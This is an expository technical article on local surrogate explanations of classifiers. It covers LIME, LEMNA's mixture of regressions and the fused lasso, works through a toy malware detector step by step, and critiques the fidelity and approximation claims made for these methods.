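# Local Surrogate Explanations of Non-linear Classifiers: Fidelity against Sparsity

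## What is a local surrogate explanation?

A local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain one decision of a complex classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless files, usually after training on labelled examples. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks with hundreds of thousands or even millions of internal units, and nobody can tell from those units why the network put a particular file in a particular class. Without examining these units, an explainer program makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, most often a weighted sum of a few features. The weights serve as the explanation. The simple model is a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier, and local because it only has to match the classifier on inputs close to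 the one being explained.

A local surrogate involves a compromise between fidelity, which is how closely it matches the classifier, and sparsity, which is the use of few features. A weighted sum of five features is easy to read, but a neural network rarely behaves like one, even over a small region. Much of the research on local surrogates concerns how much fidelity a user has to give up for sparsity, or the reverse.

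Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, counted 21,343 papers that cited the original by January 2025. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, replaced LIME's single weighted sum with a mixture of several to explain security classifiers.

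### Why an analyst wants more than a score

Suppose a malware detector gives a file a score of 0.8 and flags it. An analyst now has to decide whether to quarantine the file, investigate further or dismiss the alarm. The score is little help with that decision, so the analyst wants to know why the file received it. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) argues more generally that a detector's score alone does not meet an investigator's needs.

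Guo and colleagues turn that question into a task for a program, which takes an input and the label the classifier assigned to it and finds a small set of features that contributed most to the label. They also point out that security work tolerates less error here than image analysis does. A viewer can still understand an explanation of a photograph that highlights a few wrong pixels at the edge of an orange, but one wrongly highlighted byte in program code can send an analyst to the wrong instruction. Security teams also commonly use pre-trained models whose architecture, parameters or training data they do not have, so the explainer often has to work without this information.

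Tools for screening PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, already use explanations of this kind. *MalGuard* (2025) uses LIME to pick the ten non-zero features that most influenced a verdict, then traces them back to the source code. For a package named pandas-numpy-8.19.3, it identified sensitive calls on particular lines of the set-up script and of an installer file. *eDySec* (2026) shows features for and against a decision. For one harmless package, features that record state transitions and file operations supported the verdict, while features for process operations and for input and output counted against it. Attributions name low-level features such as header fields or imported functions, and *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* stresses that these are not yet behaviours. An analyst still has to work out what behaviour they indicate.

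### LIME step by step

An invented detector, small enough to check by hand, shows what happens inside. It looks at three features of a program. The first, z1, is on if the program imports a function for downloading files. The second, z2, is on if it imports a function for launching other programs. The third, z3, is on if the file header contains a company name. The detector's score is

f = 0.8·z1·z2

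so a program that can both download and launch gets 0.8, and every other program gets 0. The company name makes no difference. The flagged file has all three features: it is the input (1,1,1).

LIME first describes the input with on/off features, which may differ from the features the classifier uses. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers derived from words, but LIME describes the document by which words are present. It describes an image by which patches are visible. Knab and colleagues write this description as a mask, a string of ones and zeros in which 1 means a feature keeps its original value and 0 means something else replaces it. The input being explained is the mask of all ones. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. No list of present and absent patches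 can account for that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

The program then nullifies features at random, which means removing them from the input, usually by setting them to zero or to some neutral value. Words are easy to remove, but methods vary. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe deleting them, whereas *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes replacing them with a placeholder for unknown words. For images, the program turns patches grey or fills them with their average colour. For tabular data, which includes most feature lists for malware, it draws a replacement from some distribution or inserts a reference value. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory,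 and points out that the analyst has to choose how to treat a missing feature, and that different choices give different attributions for the same model and file. The same warning applies to LIME, which also has to replace missing features with something.

A program can try all eight masks for three features, but a hundred features have more than 10^30, so LIME draws a sample; Mardaoui and Garreau give 5,000 as the default sample size for text. The sampling method also varies. The text version first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all equally likely, and then picks which words. With three features, this would turn all of them off a third of the time. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe an image version that draws every mask with equal probability. A surrogate's neighbourhood is the distribution of altered inputs on which it is fitted and judged. In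 the running example, the neighbourhood is the eight masks, equally weighted.

LIME then turns each mask back into a proper input, feeds it to the target classifier (the complex model whose decision needs explaining) and records the probability of the class in question, here the malware score. Recording only a yes or no would discard most of the information. In the example, the classifier returns 0.8 for the two masks with both z1 and z2 on and 0 for the other six.

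Altered inputs that resemble the original should count for more, so each one gets a weight that falls with distance:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the mask and the mask of all ones, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight drops as D grows. With straight-line distance, D² is the number of nullified features. For σ = 1, the original has weight 1, a copy with one feature off has 0.37, a copy with two off has 0.14 and a copy with all three off has 0.05. Both the value of σ and the random choice of masks can change the explanation. The running example avoids both effects by using every mask once with the same weight.

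All that remains is to choose at most k features and fit their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues express the whole procedure as one minimisation:

explanation = the model g in G with the smallest L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

In this formula f is the target classifier and G is the family of simple models under consideration, which for LIME means weighted sums. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f nearby:

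L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

For each altered input, the program squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies it by the distance weight. It then adds up the results for all the altered inputs. The last term, Ω, measures complexity. In LIME, Ω is zero if g gives non-zero weight to at most k features and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. The number k is called the sparsity budget.

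Once the features are fixed, weighted least squares gives the weights exactly. The best weights are (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z is a matrix with one mask per row and an extra column of ones for the intercept (the constant term), W is a diagonal matrix of the distance weights, and y is a column of the recorded outputs. LIME's usual implementation uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on squared weights, but Mardaoui and Garreau show that the penalty hardly affects the result with thousands of samples and a few dozen words.

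### The surrogate for the small detector

Because the eight masks count equally, the weights in the running example need no matrices. Each weight is the average score with the feature on minus the average score with it off. With z1 on, the detector returns 0.8 on two masks out of four, an average of 0.4; with z1 off it always returns 0. So z1 gets a weight of 0.4, and by the same reasoning z2 gets 0.4. For z3 the averages are 0.2 and 0.2, which makes its weight zero. The intercept has to bring the surrogate's average to the detector's overall average of 0.2, and it comes out at −0.2. The surrogate is

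g = −0.2 + 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2

Since z3 affects neither model, four rows cover all eight masks.

| z1 | z2 | Detector f | Surrogate g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The surrogate puts weight on the two relevant features and none on the irrelevant one. Mardaoui and Garreau proved a similar result for LIME on text. When the classifier is a product of on/off features, the words in the product get large positive weights and the others get weights close to zero, at least for long documents and a wide kernel. They also proved that the explanation of a sum of two classifiers is the sum of their explanations, as long as LIME does not discard any features. If the small detector added 0.1 to its output for a company name, the surrogate would gain a weight of 0.1 on z3 and nothing else would change.

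The surrogate's numbers are less satisfactory than its choice of functions. It gives the flagged file a score of 0.6, where the detector gives 0.8. (Some methods prevent this through anchoring, which requires the surrogate to match the classifier's output exactly at the explained input.) When both functions are missing, the surrogate gives −0.2, which makes no sense as a malware score. An analyst could also misread the download function's weight of 0.4 as meaning that removing the function would lower the score by 0.4, but removing it from the flagged file lowers the detector's score from 0.8 to 0. The weight is 0.4 because it is an average over masks, and removing the download function lowers the score by 0.8 when the launch function is present and has no effect when it is absent.

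### Measuring fidelity and sparsity

The fidelity error is the average gap between the surrogate and the target classifier over the neighbourhood, so a lower error means higher fidelity. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) defines it as the expected squared gap, divided by four because outputs in its setting run from −1 to +1. Without the division, the surrogate above has a fidelity error of 0.04, because every gap in the table is either 0.2 or −0.2. The paper studies fidelity error partly as a stand-in for relevance error, which measures how far the classifier's output differs from the explained decision on inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

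Whether 0.04 is good depends on how much the detector's output varies to begin with. A surrogate that ignored the features altogether and always gave the average, 0.2, would have an error of 0.12. R-squared makes the comparison explicit. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give the local version, in which both sums use the distance weights:

R² = 1 − (squared gaps between classifier and surrogate) / (squared gaps between classifier and its own average)

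An R-squared of 1 means the surrogate matches the classifier perfectly over the neighbourhood, and 0 means it does no better than the constant. Here R-squared is 1 − 0.04/0.12, or 2/3.

Sparsity is measured by counting the non-zero weights, of which this surrogate has two. The count here excludes the intercept, although Koriche and colleagues include it. They cite psychological studies as a reason to keep the count low. In these studies, people held about seven items in short-term memory and could handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Ribeiro and colleagues argue less formally that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected.

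There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of a hundred, too many to fit a surrogate for each. LIME therefore uses the lasso, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani popularised in 1996. The lasso replaces the count of features with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 0.8 for the surrogate above. It minimises the average squared gap plus λ times the L1 norm, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

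In the running example the effect is easy to follow. With the intercept at its best value, the fidelity error of any weighted sum with weights w1, w2 and w3 is

0.04 + ¼(w1 − 0.4)² + ¼(w2 − 0.4)² + ¼·w3²

Adding λ times the L1 norm reduces w1 and w2 from 0.4 to 0.4 − 2λ. At λ = 0.1 both are 0.2, and from λ = 0.2 onwards both are exactly zero. A ridge penalty of the same strength would give 0.4/(1 + 4λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so ridge regression alone never drops a feature.

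LIME uses the lasso only to select features. It starts with λ so high that every weight is zero, lowers it until k features have entered, then discards the shrunken weights and refits the chosen features by least squares. In the example, this restores both weights to 0.4. The procedure is an approximation and can produce ties: z1 and z2 enter at the same moment, so with a budget of one the choice between them is arbitrary. Some programs called LIME select features differently. According to the manual on CRAN, the public archive for the statistical language R, the R version offers the lasso only as an option. By default, it adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits a ridge regression and keeps the features with the largest weights. Two analysts who both report "a LIME explanation" of the same file may therefore have used different selection rules.

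### Two reasons for a poor fit

The fidelity error formula also separates two kinds of loss. Dropping z1 or z2 from the surrogate sets its weight to zero and adds ¼ × 0.4², or 0.04, to the error. The other loss is the formula's leading term, also 0.04, which is the same whatever the weights are. The table shows the best surrogate for each budget.

| Budget k | Best surrogate | Fidelity error | R² | Output at (1,1,1) |
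|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4·z1 (or 0.4·z2) | 0.08 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 + 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 + 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 | 0.04 | 2/3 | 0.6 |

Going from one feature to two halves the error, so that half came from the explanation being too short. Adding a third feature changes nothing, because the remaining error comes from linearity. The detector responds to a combination of features, and a weighted sum cannot express that one feature matters only when another is present. A single product term, 0.8·z1·z2, matches the detector on all eight masks. A bad fit therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation is too short, and an analyst who asks for more features may get a longer list that is no more faithful.

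The same thing happens with real classifiers, and features can overlap as well as depend on each other. Sokol and Flach explained an image that a neural network had labelled as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches, which were adjacent, weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second raised it by only 4 percentage points, to 81%, despite that patch's weight of 0.3. The two patches apparently carried much the same information, but a weighted sum adds a separate contribution for each.

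Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a classifier may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the explained input. They added that a program can estimate the fit on its own samples and show it to the user. Yao and colleagues ask anyone who presents a local surrogate to state the neighbourhood and report the goodness of fit.

The early results for LIME did little to test this point. In the 2016 tests, it recovered over 90% of the features that mattered to simple text classifiers, and the number of participants who trusted a deliberately bad husky-or-wolf classifier fell from 10 to 3 out of 27 after they saw explanations. But a surrogate can find the right features without closely matching the classifier's outputs. The surrogate for the small detector would recover all the features that matter, with an R-squared of only 2/3.

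## Why and how is a mixture of linear models fitted?

The surrogate for the small detector had an error that adding features could not remove, because the detector responds to a combination of features, which a weighted sum cannot represent. Guo and colleagues expected the same problem in security classifiers and designed LEMNA to handle it. Like LIME, LEMNA nullifies random features and records the classifier's outputs. It then fits several weighted sums to those outputs at once and uses one as the explanation.

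### The case against a single weighted sum

Guo and colleagues had two classifiers in mind. One finds where functions begin in compiled code, which analysts need to know before they can turn a program back into readable instructions. It takes sequences of up to 200 bytes and predicts for each byte whether a function starts there. The other separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones using 135 on/off features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript.

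The function finder is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence element by element and carries information from one element to the next. A single byte gives the network little information. For example, the byte 31 (in hexadecimal) encodes an exclusive-or instruction and often occurs in the middle of functions, but the bytes 31 ed 5e together begin a standard start-up routine called _start. The network can learn this combination. A weighted sum, however, gives ed the same contribution whatever comes before it, so it misrepresents any decision that depends on several bytes occurring together.

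Their other objection is to LIME's assumption that the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's predicted class changes, is nearly flat close to the explained input. In a complex network the flat part may be very small, so many altered copies of the input fall outside it, and the surrogate averages over parts of the boundary that run in different directions. Sparse feature lists, in which most entries are zero, make the boundary even less smooth.

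LEMNA addresses each objection separately. The fused lasso, which limits the differences between neighbouring weights, is meant to handle features that depend on each other, and the mixture is meant to handle the curved boundary. With on/off features, though, the two problems are hard to tell apart, and in the small detector they are the same problem.

### The mixture model

LEMNA treats each output of the target classifier as a random draw from a sum of K bell curves:

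y ∼ π1·N(β1·x, σ1²) + … + πK·N(βK·x, σK²)

Here x is an altered copy of the input and y is the classifier's output for it. Each of the K components has its own list of weights, βk, and βk·x is the sum of the entries of x weighted by βk. N(m, σ²) is the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and variance σ². The share of component k in the mixture is πk. These shares add up to 1 and are unrelated to LIME's distance weight π(z).

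The formula treats each output as if it were produced by picking a component at random with probability πk, computing that component's weighted sum for x, and adding some noise. The classifier always returns the same output for the same input, but treating its outputs as random makes it possible to sort the altered copies into groups, each of which one weighted sum can fit.

For both classifiers, Guo and colleagues fitted six components to 500 altered copies, and they report almost the same error with four components. When a classifier has more than two classes, they fit a separate mixture for each class. A single mixture for all classes would have many more parameters, so each explanation would need more copies and more computing time.

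### Fitting the components

Fitting the components by least squares requires knowing which component each copy belongs to, which in turn depends on the components. Neither is known in advance, so LEMNA uses expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between working out which copy belongs where and fitting the components.

In the E-step, the program computes responsibilities. The responsibility of component k for copy i is the estimated probability that this component produced the copy's output:

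rik = πk·N(yi; βk·xi, σk²) / Σj πj·N(yi; βj·xi, σj²)

N(y; m, σ²) is now the height of the bell curve at y, which is proportional to (1/σ)·exp(−(y − m)²/2σ²). A component therefore has a high responsibility if its weighted sum is close to the recorded output and its share is large.

In the M-step, the program holds the responsibilities fixed and updates everything else:

nk = Σi rik

πk = nk / N

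σk² = Σi rik·(yi − βk·xi)² / nk

βk = the weights with the smallest Σi rik·(yi − βk·xi)², subject to Σj |βkj − βk(j−1)| ≤ S

The number nk is the component's total responsibility, which need not be a whole number, and N is the number of copies. The condition on βk is the fused lasso, with S as the limit. Without this condition, the procedure would be ordinary EM for a mixture of regressions. The program repeats both steps until the components stop changing.

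These are the standard formulas. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure inconsistently. In their main text, they assign each copy wholly to one component before refitting the weights, but in their appendix they use fractional responsibilities for the shares and variances. The appendix also contains misprints, including a wrong index in the sum for nk and a log πk where log σk belongs. Anyone reimplementing LEMNA has to choose between the two versions, and the choice can affect the explanation.

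Each round of EM raises the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the recorded outputs, but the algorithm can stop at a solution far from the best one. In *Bayesian Modelling and Inference on Mixtures of Distributions*, Marin, Mengersen and Robert drew 500 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves and ran EM from five random starting points. Two runs reached the better solution, and the other three stopped at one with a much lower likelihood.

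They also point out that the likelihood often has no upper limit. If a component passes exactly through a data point, the height of its bell curve there grows without bound as its variance shrinks to zero. This matters in practice for surrogates, because a classifier's outputs contain no noise and exact fits are easy to obtain. LEMNA's published formula for the variance σk² sets no lower limit.

### Two components for the small detector

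The running example illustrates the procedure with two components, without an intercept, fitted to the eight masks. The standard deviation is fixed at 0.05 because a free variance would collapse almost at once. The fused lasso is left out for now. Component A starts with the weights (0, 0, 0) and component B with (0.4, 0.4, 0), each with a share of one half.

On the two masks with both functions present, the detector and B give 0.8 while A gives 0, so B's responsibility is practically 1. On the four masks with only one function, the detector and A give 0 while B gives 0.4, eight standard deviations away, so A's responsibility is practically 1. On the last two masks, with neither function, both components correctly give 0, so they divide the responsibility according to their shares.

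B's total responsibility is therefore 2 plus half of 2, or 3, and its new share is 3/8, or 0.375. The weights do not change. In the next two rounds B's share falls to 0.344 and then 0.336, and it eventually settles at 1/3, leaving 2/3 for A. The table gives the output of each component, the average of the two outputs weighted by share, and whichever component's output is closer to the detector's.

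| z1 | z2 | Detector | A | B | Weighted average | Closer of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fidelity error | | | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

To explain a decision, LEMNA picks the component that best approximates the boundary near the input and ranks the features by that component's weights. Guo and colleagues give no formula for "best", but they illustrate it with a line that passes through the explained input. By that standard, LEMNA chooses B for the flagged file, since B gives exactly 0.8 there, whereas LIME's surrogate gave 0.6. The download and launch functions tie at 0.4, and the company name ranks last at 0.

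B achieves this by fitting the rest of the neighbourhood less well. Its fidelity error over all eight masks is 0.08, twice that of LIME's surrogate, although LIME's has the advantage of an intercept. B's weights can also be misread in the same way as LIME's, because they still understate the effect of removing one function from the flagged file.

### Different weights that fit equally well

B's weights are also not unique. The masks for which B is responsible require only that the first two weights add up to 0.8 and that the third is zero, so (0.8, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0) fit as well as (0.4, 0.4, 0). An analyst would read (0.8, 0, 0) as "the file can download" and (0, 0.8, 0) as "the file can launch programs", which are different reasons for raising an alarm.

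The one-sided lists do better than the even split because they also fit some of the masks that belong to A. With the weights (0.8, 0, 0), B gives the correct 0 on the two masks where only the launch function is present, so both components fit those masks. The shares settle at one half each, and the likelihood is almost three times as high as with the even split. EM reaches a one-sided list from even a slightly uneven start. If B starts at (0.41, 0.39, 0), one round in exact arithmetic takes it to about (0.77, 0.03, 0), and the next takes it to (0.8, 0, 0). If it starts at (0.39, 0.41, 0), it ends at (0, 0.8, 0). A difference of 0.02 in the initial weights therefore determines which function the explanation names.

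Guo and colleagues use whole assignments in their main text. If B then receives only the masks where both functions are present, the data do not break the tie at all, and the result depends on the fused lasso and on the program that solves the regression.

This could easily happen with the real classifiers. Guo and colleagues count K × (M + 2) parameters for a mixture of K components over M features, since each component has M weights, a share and a variance. That comes to 822 parameters for the PDF classifier and 1,212 for the function finder, but each explanation uses only 500 altered copies. Each component of the PDF mixture has 135 weights, fitted to about 83 copies on average.

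Some of those weights have no effect, because a feature that is already off in the file stays off in every copy. The number of weights that matter therefore depends on the file. For the function finder, Guo and colleagues also set a fused-lasso limit of 0.0001, which keeps the weights very close to one another. For the PDF classifier they set it at 10,000, which is far too loose to narrow down the weights when the outputs lie between 0 and 1. A PDF file with many active features could therefore have several explanations that fit the same copies equally well.

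### Can a mixture approximate any boundary?

Guo and colleagues justify the mixture with a strong claim. Given enough data, they write, it can approximate a decision boundary almost perfectly, whether the boundary is linear or not. They first write the model's prediction as the weighted average of its components, but a line of algebra shows that this average cannot bend:

Σk πk·(βk·x) = (Σk πk·βk)·x

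The bracket on the right is a fixed list of numbers, so the average is a single weighted sum, no matter how many components it includes. In the running example, the list is (0.13, 0.13, 0), which gives the flagged file a score of 0.27. This is further from 0.8 than the score from LIME's single surrogate.

The same algebra applies to the paper's first version of the fitting problem, which minimises the gap between this average and the classifier's outputs, subject to a fused-lasso limit. If every component's weights satisfy that limit, so does their average, so one regression with the same limit could do exactly as well as six. EM produces a different result only because it instead maximises the likelihood of the outputs under the sum of bell curves.

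For the approximation claim, Guo and colleagues cite the chapter by Marin and colleagues, but the point made there is that a mixture with enough components approximates most probability distributions well. One of the chapter's examples is an 1887 study of the heights of conscripts in central France. The heights clustered around two values, which a mixture of men from the plains and men from the mountains accounts for. Such a mixture describes the distribution of heights in the population, but we cannot use it to predict a particular conscript's height unless we know where he comes from.

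A mixture of regressions with fixed shares has the same limitation. For the flagged file, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1/3 to outputs near 0.8 and about 2/3 to outputs near 0, while the detector returns 0.8 every time. Adding components would not fix this, because each component's share is the same at every input.

The claim also appears in two other papers by the same group. *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites the chapter for the statement that a regression mixture can approximate any probability density. A page later, it states without further argument that a mixture can approximate any learning model. *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) moves from densities to learning models in the same way, and the LEMNA paper cites the chapter directly for the claim about decision boundaries.

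A mixture becomes non-linear only when a component is selected for each input. The last column of the table uses whichever component is closer to the detector's output for each mask, and it matches the detector on all eight. This selection depends on knowing the detector's output, as do the responsibilities in the E-step. For a new input whose output is unknown, the model can use only its fixed shares. If it picked the component with the larger share, it would pick A every time and give every file a score of 0.

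This may not matter much for a single explanation, since the explainer already has the classifier's output for the explained input, but it matters a great deal for measuring fidelity. In the example, the same fitted mixture has an error of 0.08 if the prediction is the weighted average and zero if it is the closer component's output. The second error is zero because the closer component is chosen using the classifier's output, which is the value the mixture is meant to predict.

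### Mixtures of experts

There is an established way to let the input select the component. In a mixture of experts, the shares depend on x. Michael Jordan and Robert Jacobs combined such models with EM in a 1994 paper, which Guo and colleagues cite as a source for mixture regression. The usual form is

πk(x) = exp(vk·x) / Σj exp(vj·x)

where each vk is a further list of weights, normally with an intercept. This part of the model is called the gate. It computes a score for every component from the input alone and turns the scores into shares, so it also works for inputs that the classifier has never processed. The weighted average is no longer linear, because the shares now change from one input to the next.

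A gate fixes the surrogate in the running example without changing A or B. It gives B a share of 1/(1 + exp(15 − 10·z1 − 10·z2)) and A the rest. With both functions present, B's share is 0.993 and the weighted average is 0.79. With one function, B's share drops to 0.007 and the average to 0.003. With neither, the average is 0. The surrogate now matches the detector almost perfectly without needing the detector's output.

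The gate makes the explanation longer. B's weights show how the score changes where B applies, and the gate's weights show where that is. The analyst most needs to know that the detector reacts only to the two functions together. This information is now in the gate, so a ranking of B's weights alone would omit it. LEMNA's explanations are shorter because they have no gate, but they therefore omit the conditions under which the chosen component holds.

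### Mixtures with elastic nets

The two other papers that make the approximation claim also fit mixtures of regressions. One is the 2017 preprint, which came before LEMNA, and the other appeared in the same year as LEMNA. Both use a different penalty and a different fitting method. The penalty is the elastic net, which joins the lasso to ridge regression:

λ1·Σj |βj| + λ2·Σj βj²

Combining the lasso and ridge penalties tends to keep or drop strongly correlated features as a group. In the running example, the lasso penalty is the same for (0.8, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0), because the absolute values add up to 0.8 in both. The ridge penalty is lower for the second, because its squares add up to 0.32 rather than 0.64. If λ2 is large enough to outweigh the difference in likelihood, the explanation includes both functions. The values of λ1 and λ2 can also differ between components, so one component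 can behave like a lasso and another like a ridge regression.

The number of components is inferred from the data, up to a set maximum. Their shares follow a stick-breaking process, in which the first component receives a random fraction of a stick of length 1, the second a random fraction of what remains, and so on. If every fraction were one half, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so later components would have very small shares unless the data supported larger ones. The Bayesian fitting starts from prior distributions for all the parameters and draws many plausible sets of values by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that favours more likely values. The prior on the variances keeps them away from zero, which removes the problem of unbounded likelihood.

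In the 2017 preprint, Guo and colleagues fitted one mixture to all the samples of a class, without using altered copies. They explained each decision by looking up the component to which the sample belonged. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared gap) ranged from 0.002 to 0.026 across the ten digits, compared with 0.15 to 0.43 for LIME. The advantage was smaller on text. For a support vector machine on one newsgroup topic, the errors were almost equal, at 0.117 for the mixture and 0.122 for LIME.

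They attribute the lower error to not using random altered copies, which can introduce sampling bias. Their way of selecting components may also have helped. The program infers a sample's component partly from the classifier's output for that sample, so if that component also supplies the prediction, the mixture has information that LIME's surrogate lacks. The preprint reports no R-squared, which would have shown how much the outputs varied within each class.

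Whatever the reason for the low error, the patterns that the mixture found led to a useful test. They lay in the middle of the image for every digit, which suggested that the network could recognise only centred digits. When the group moved digits away from the centre, the network misclassified them with close to 99% confidence.

In the NeurIPS paper, Guo and colleagues also tested the method on individual images by keeping only the segments that an explanation ranked highest, nullifying the rest, and checking whether the classifier still gave the correct label. On ImageNet photographs, with ten segments kept, the classifier was correct for 85.6% of the images with the mixture's explanations, 66.1% with LIME's and 14.2% with SHAP's. On pictures of clothing, the gap was much narrower, at 100% for the mixture and 98.3% for LIME. They suggest the mixture's non-linear approximation as one possible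 reason for its better results. But the mixture also used a different penalty from LIME, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The NeurIPS paper states its assumption, which LEMNA shares, that one component is enough near the explained input. Where this assumption fails, the paper proposes assigning the input to a group of components and combining their weights linearly. The result would again be a single weighted sum, but only the relevant components would contribute to it.

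Both papers predict weaker results on recurrent networks, because the method treats features as independent, while the elements of a sequence depend on each other. LEMNA addresses this by using the fused lasso instead of the elastic net. It also replaces the random search with EM.

### How the released code chooses a component

The group has published its programs as *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*. The accompanying description calls the mixture a piecewise linear model, which would require a rule for where each piece applies. It gives one only for the elastic-net version, whose fidelity tests use the component with the most samples. That choice is reasonable there, because the purpose of that example is to find a pattern common to a whole class, but it would be a bad way to explain one decision. In the running example it would select A, which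 has a share of 2/3, and the explanation of the flagged file would be three zeros.

The description of LEMNA gives no rule. It introduces the program as a mixture regression with a fused lasso but later calls the model in the LEMNA folder simply "Fused LASSO regression". The program loads *genlasso*, an R package that computes solutions of the fused lasso and related regressions. An EM procedure could call such a package once per component in every round, but a program could also call it just once to fit a single weighted sum. The description does not show which of these the released program does.

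The separate folder for the PDF classifier contains a Bayesian mixture model with neither a fused lasso nor elastic nets. A user who follows the folder's instructions fits the mixture to a group of real PDF files and the classifier's outputs for them, whereas the LEMNA paper describes using altered copies of the one file being explained. Both the method and the neighbourhood therefore differ from those in the paper.

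## What does the fused lasso do to an explanation?

If LEMNA assigns each altered copy wholly to one component, component B of the small detector receives only the two masks with both functions on. The weights (0.8, 0, 0) fit those two masks as well as (0.4, 0.4, 0) do. The fused lasso is the part of LEMNA that can select between such equally good lists of weights, and the result depends on the order of the features.

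### Two constraints, of which LEMNA keeps one

Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, proposed the method for features that have a meaningful order. For a single regression it reads:

minimise Σi (yi − β·xi)²

subject to Σj |βj| ≤ s1 and Σj≥2 |βj − βj−1| ≤ s2

The first constraint is the ordinary lasso, written as a limit on the L1 norm instead of a penalty with strength λ, and it pushes weights to zero. The second limits the total size of the jumps between neighbouring weights, which pushes those jumps to zero and produces runs of equal weights. Together, they make most weights zero, and the others tend to form runs of equal weights.

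Guo and colleagues keep only the second constraint, with the limit S. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later explainer for network intrusion detectors, gives LEMNA's formula with both constraints, but the first does not appear in the LEMNA paper's equations.

The omission matters because a limit on jumps does not restrict the level of the weights. Two hundred equal weights use up none of S, whatever their size. A single raised weight among zeros uses twice its height, for the step up and the step down, and a run of fifty weights raised to the same height uses the same amount. LEMNA's fit therefore favours long flat runs, whether or not the weights in them are zero.

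LEMNA's explanations are short only because it ranks the features by weight after the fit and reports the top few. Those features come from a component that may use all 200 bytes, so the component's fit is little evidence of how well the top five would do alone. LIME instead refits its model on the chosen features alone and publishes the weights from that refit.

Shortening the list can also undo the grouping. Compilers often pad the space before a function with the seven-byte instruction 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00. If the fused lasso gives all seven bytes the same weight, a list of five has to leave out two of them, and the weights don't determine which two.

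### Neighbours in the running example

Suppose the detector's features are ordered z1, z2, z3, with the two functions side by side. The even split (0.4, 0.4, 0) has one jump of 0.4, between the launch function and the company name. The one-sided list (0.8, 0, 0) has one jump of 0.8, and (0, 0.8, 0) has two jumps that total 1.6. With S = 0.4, the even split is the only allowed list that fits both masks exactly, so the fused lasso breaks the tie and the explanation includes both functions.

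A tighter limit spoils the fit. At S = 0 all three weights must equal some number b. The component then gives 2b for the mask without the company name and 3b for the mask with it, and the detector returns 0.8 for both. The least-squares compromise is

b = 0.8·(2 + 3) / (2² + 3²) = 0.31

which gives 0.62 and 0.92, a root mean square error of 0.16. The company name, which the detector ignores, now has the same weight as the two functions.

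Moving the company name between the functions changes the order to z1, z3, z2. The weights then have to fall for the company name and rise again for the launch function, so an exact fit needs S = 0.8. With S = 0.4, the best available weights are 0.35 for each function and 0.15 for the company name. These weights give 0.71 and 0.86, with an error of 0.08.

| Order of features | S | Download (z1) | Launch (z2) | Company name (z3) | Root mean square error |
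|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| z1, z2, z3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| z1, z2, z3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| z1, z3, z2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| z1, z3, z2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

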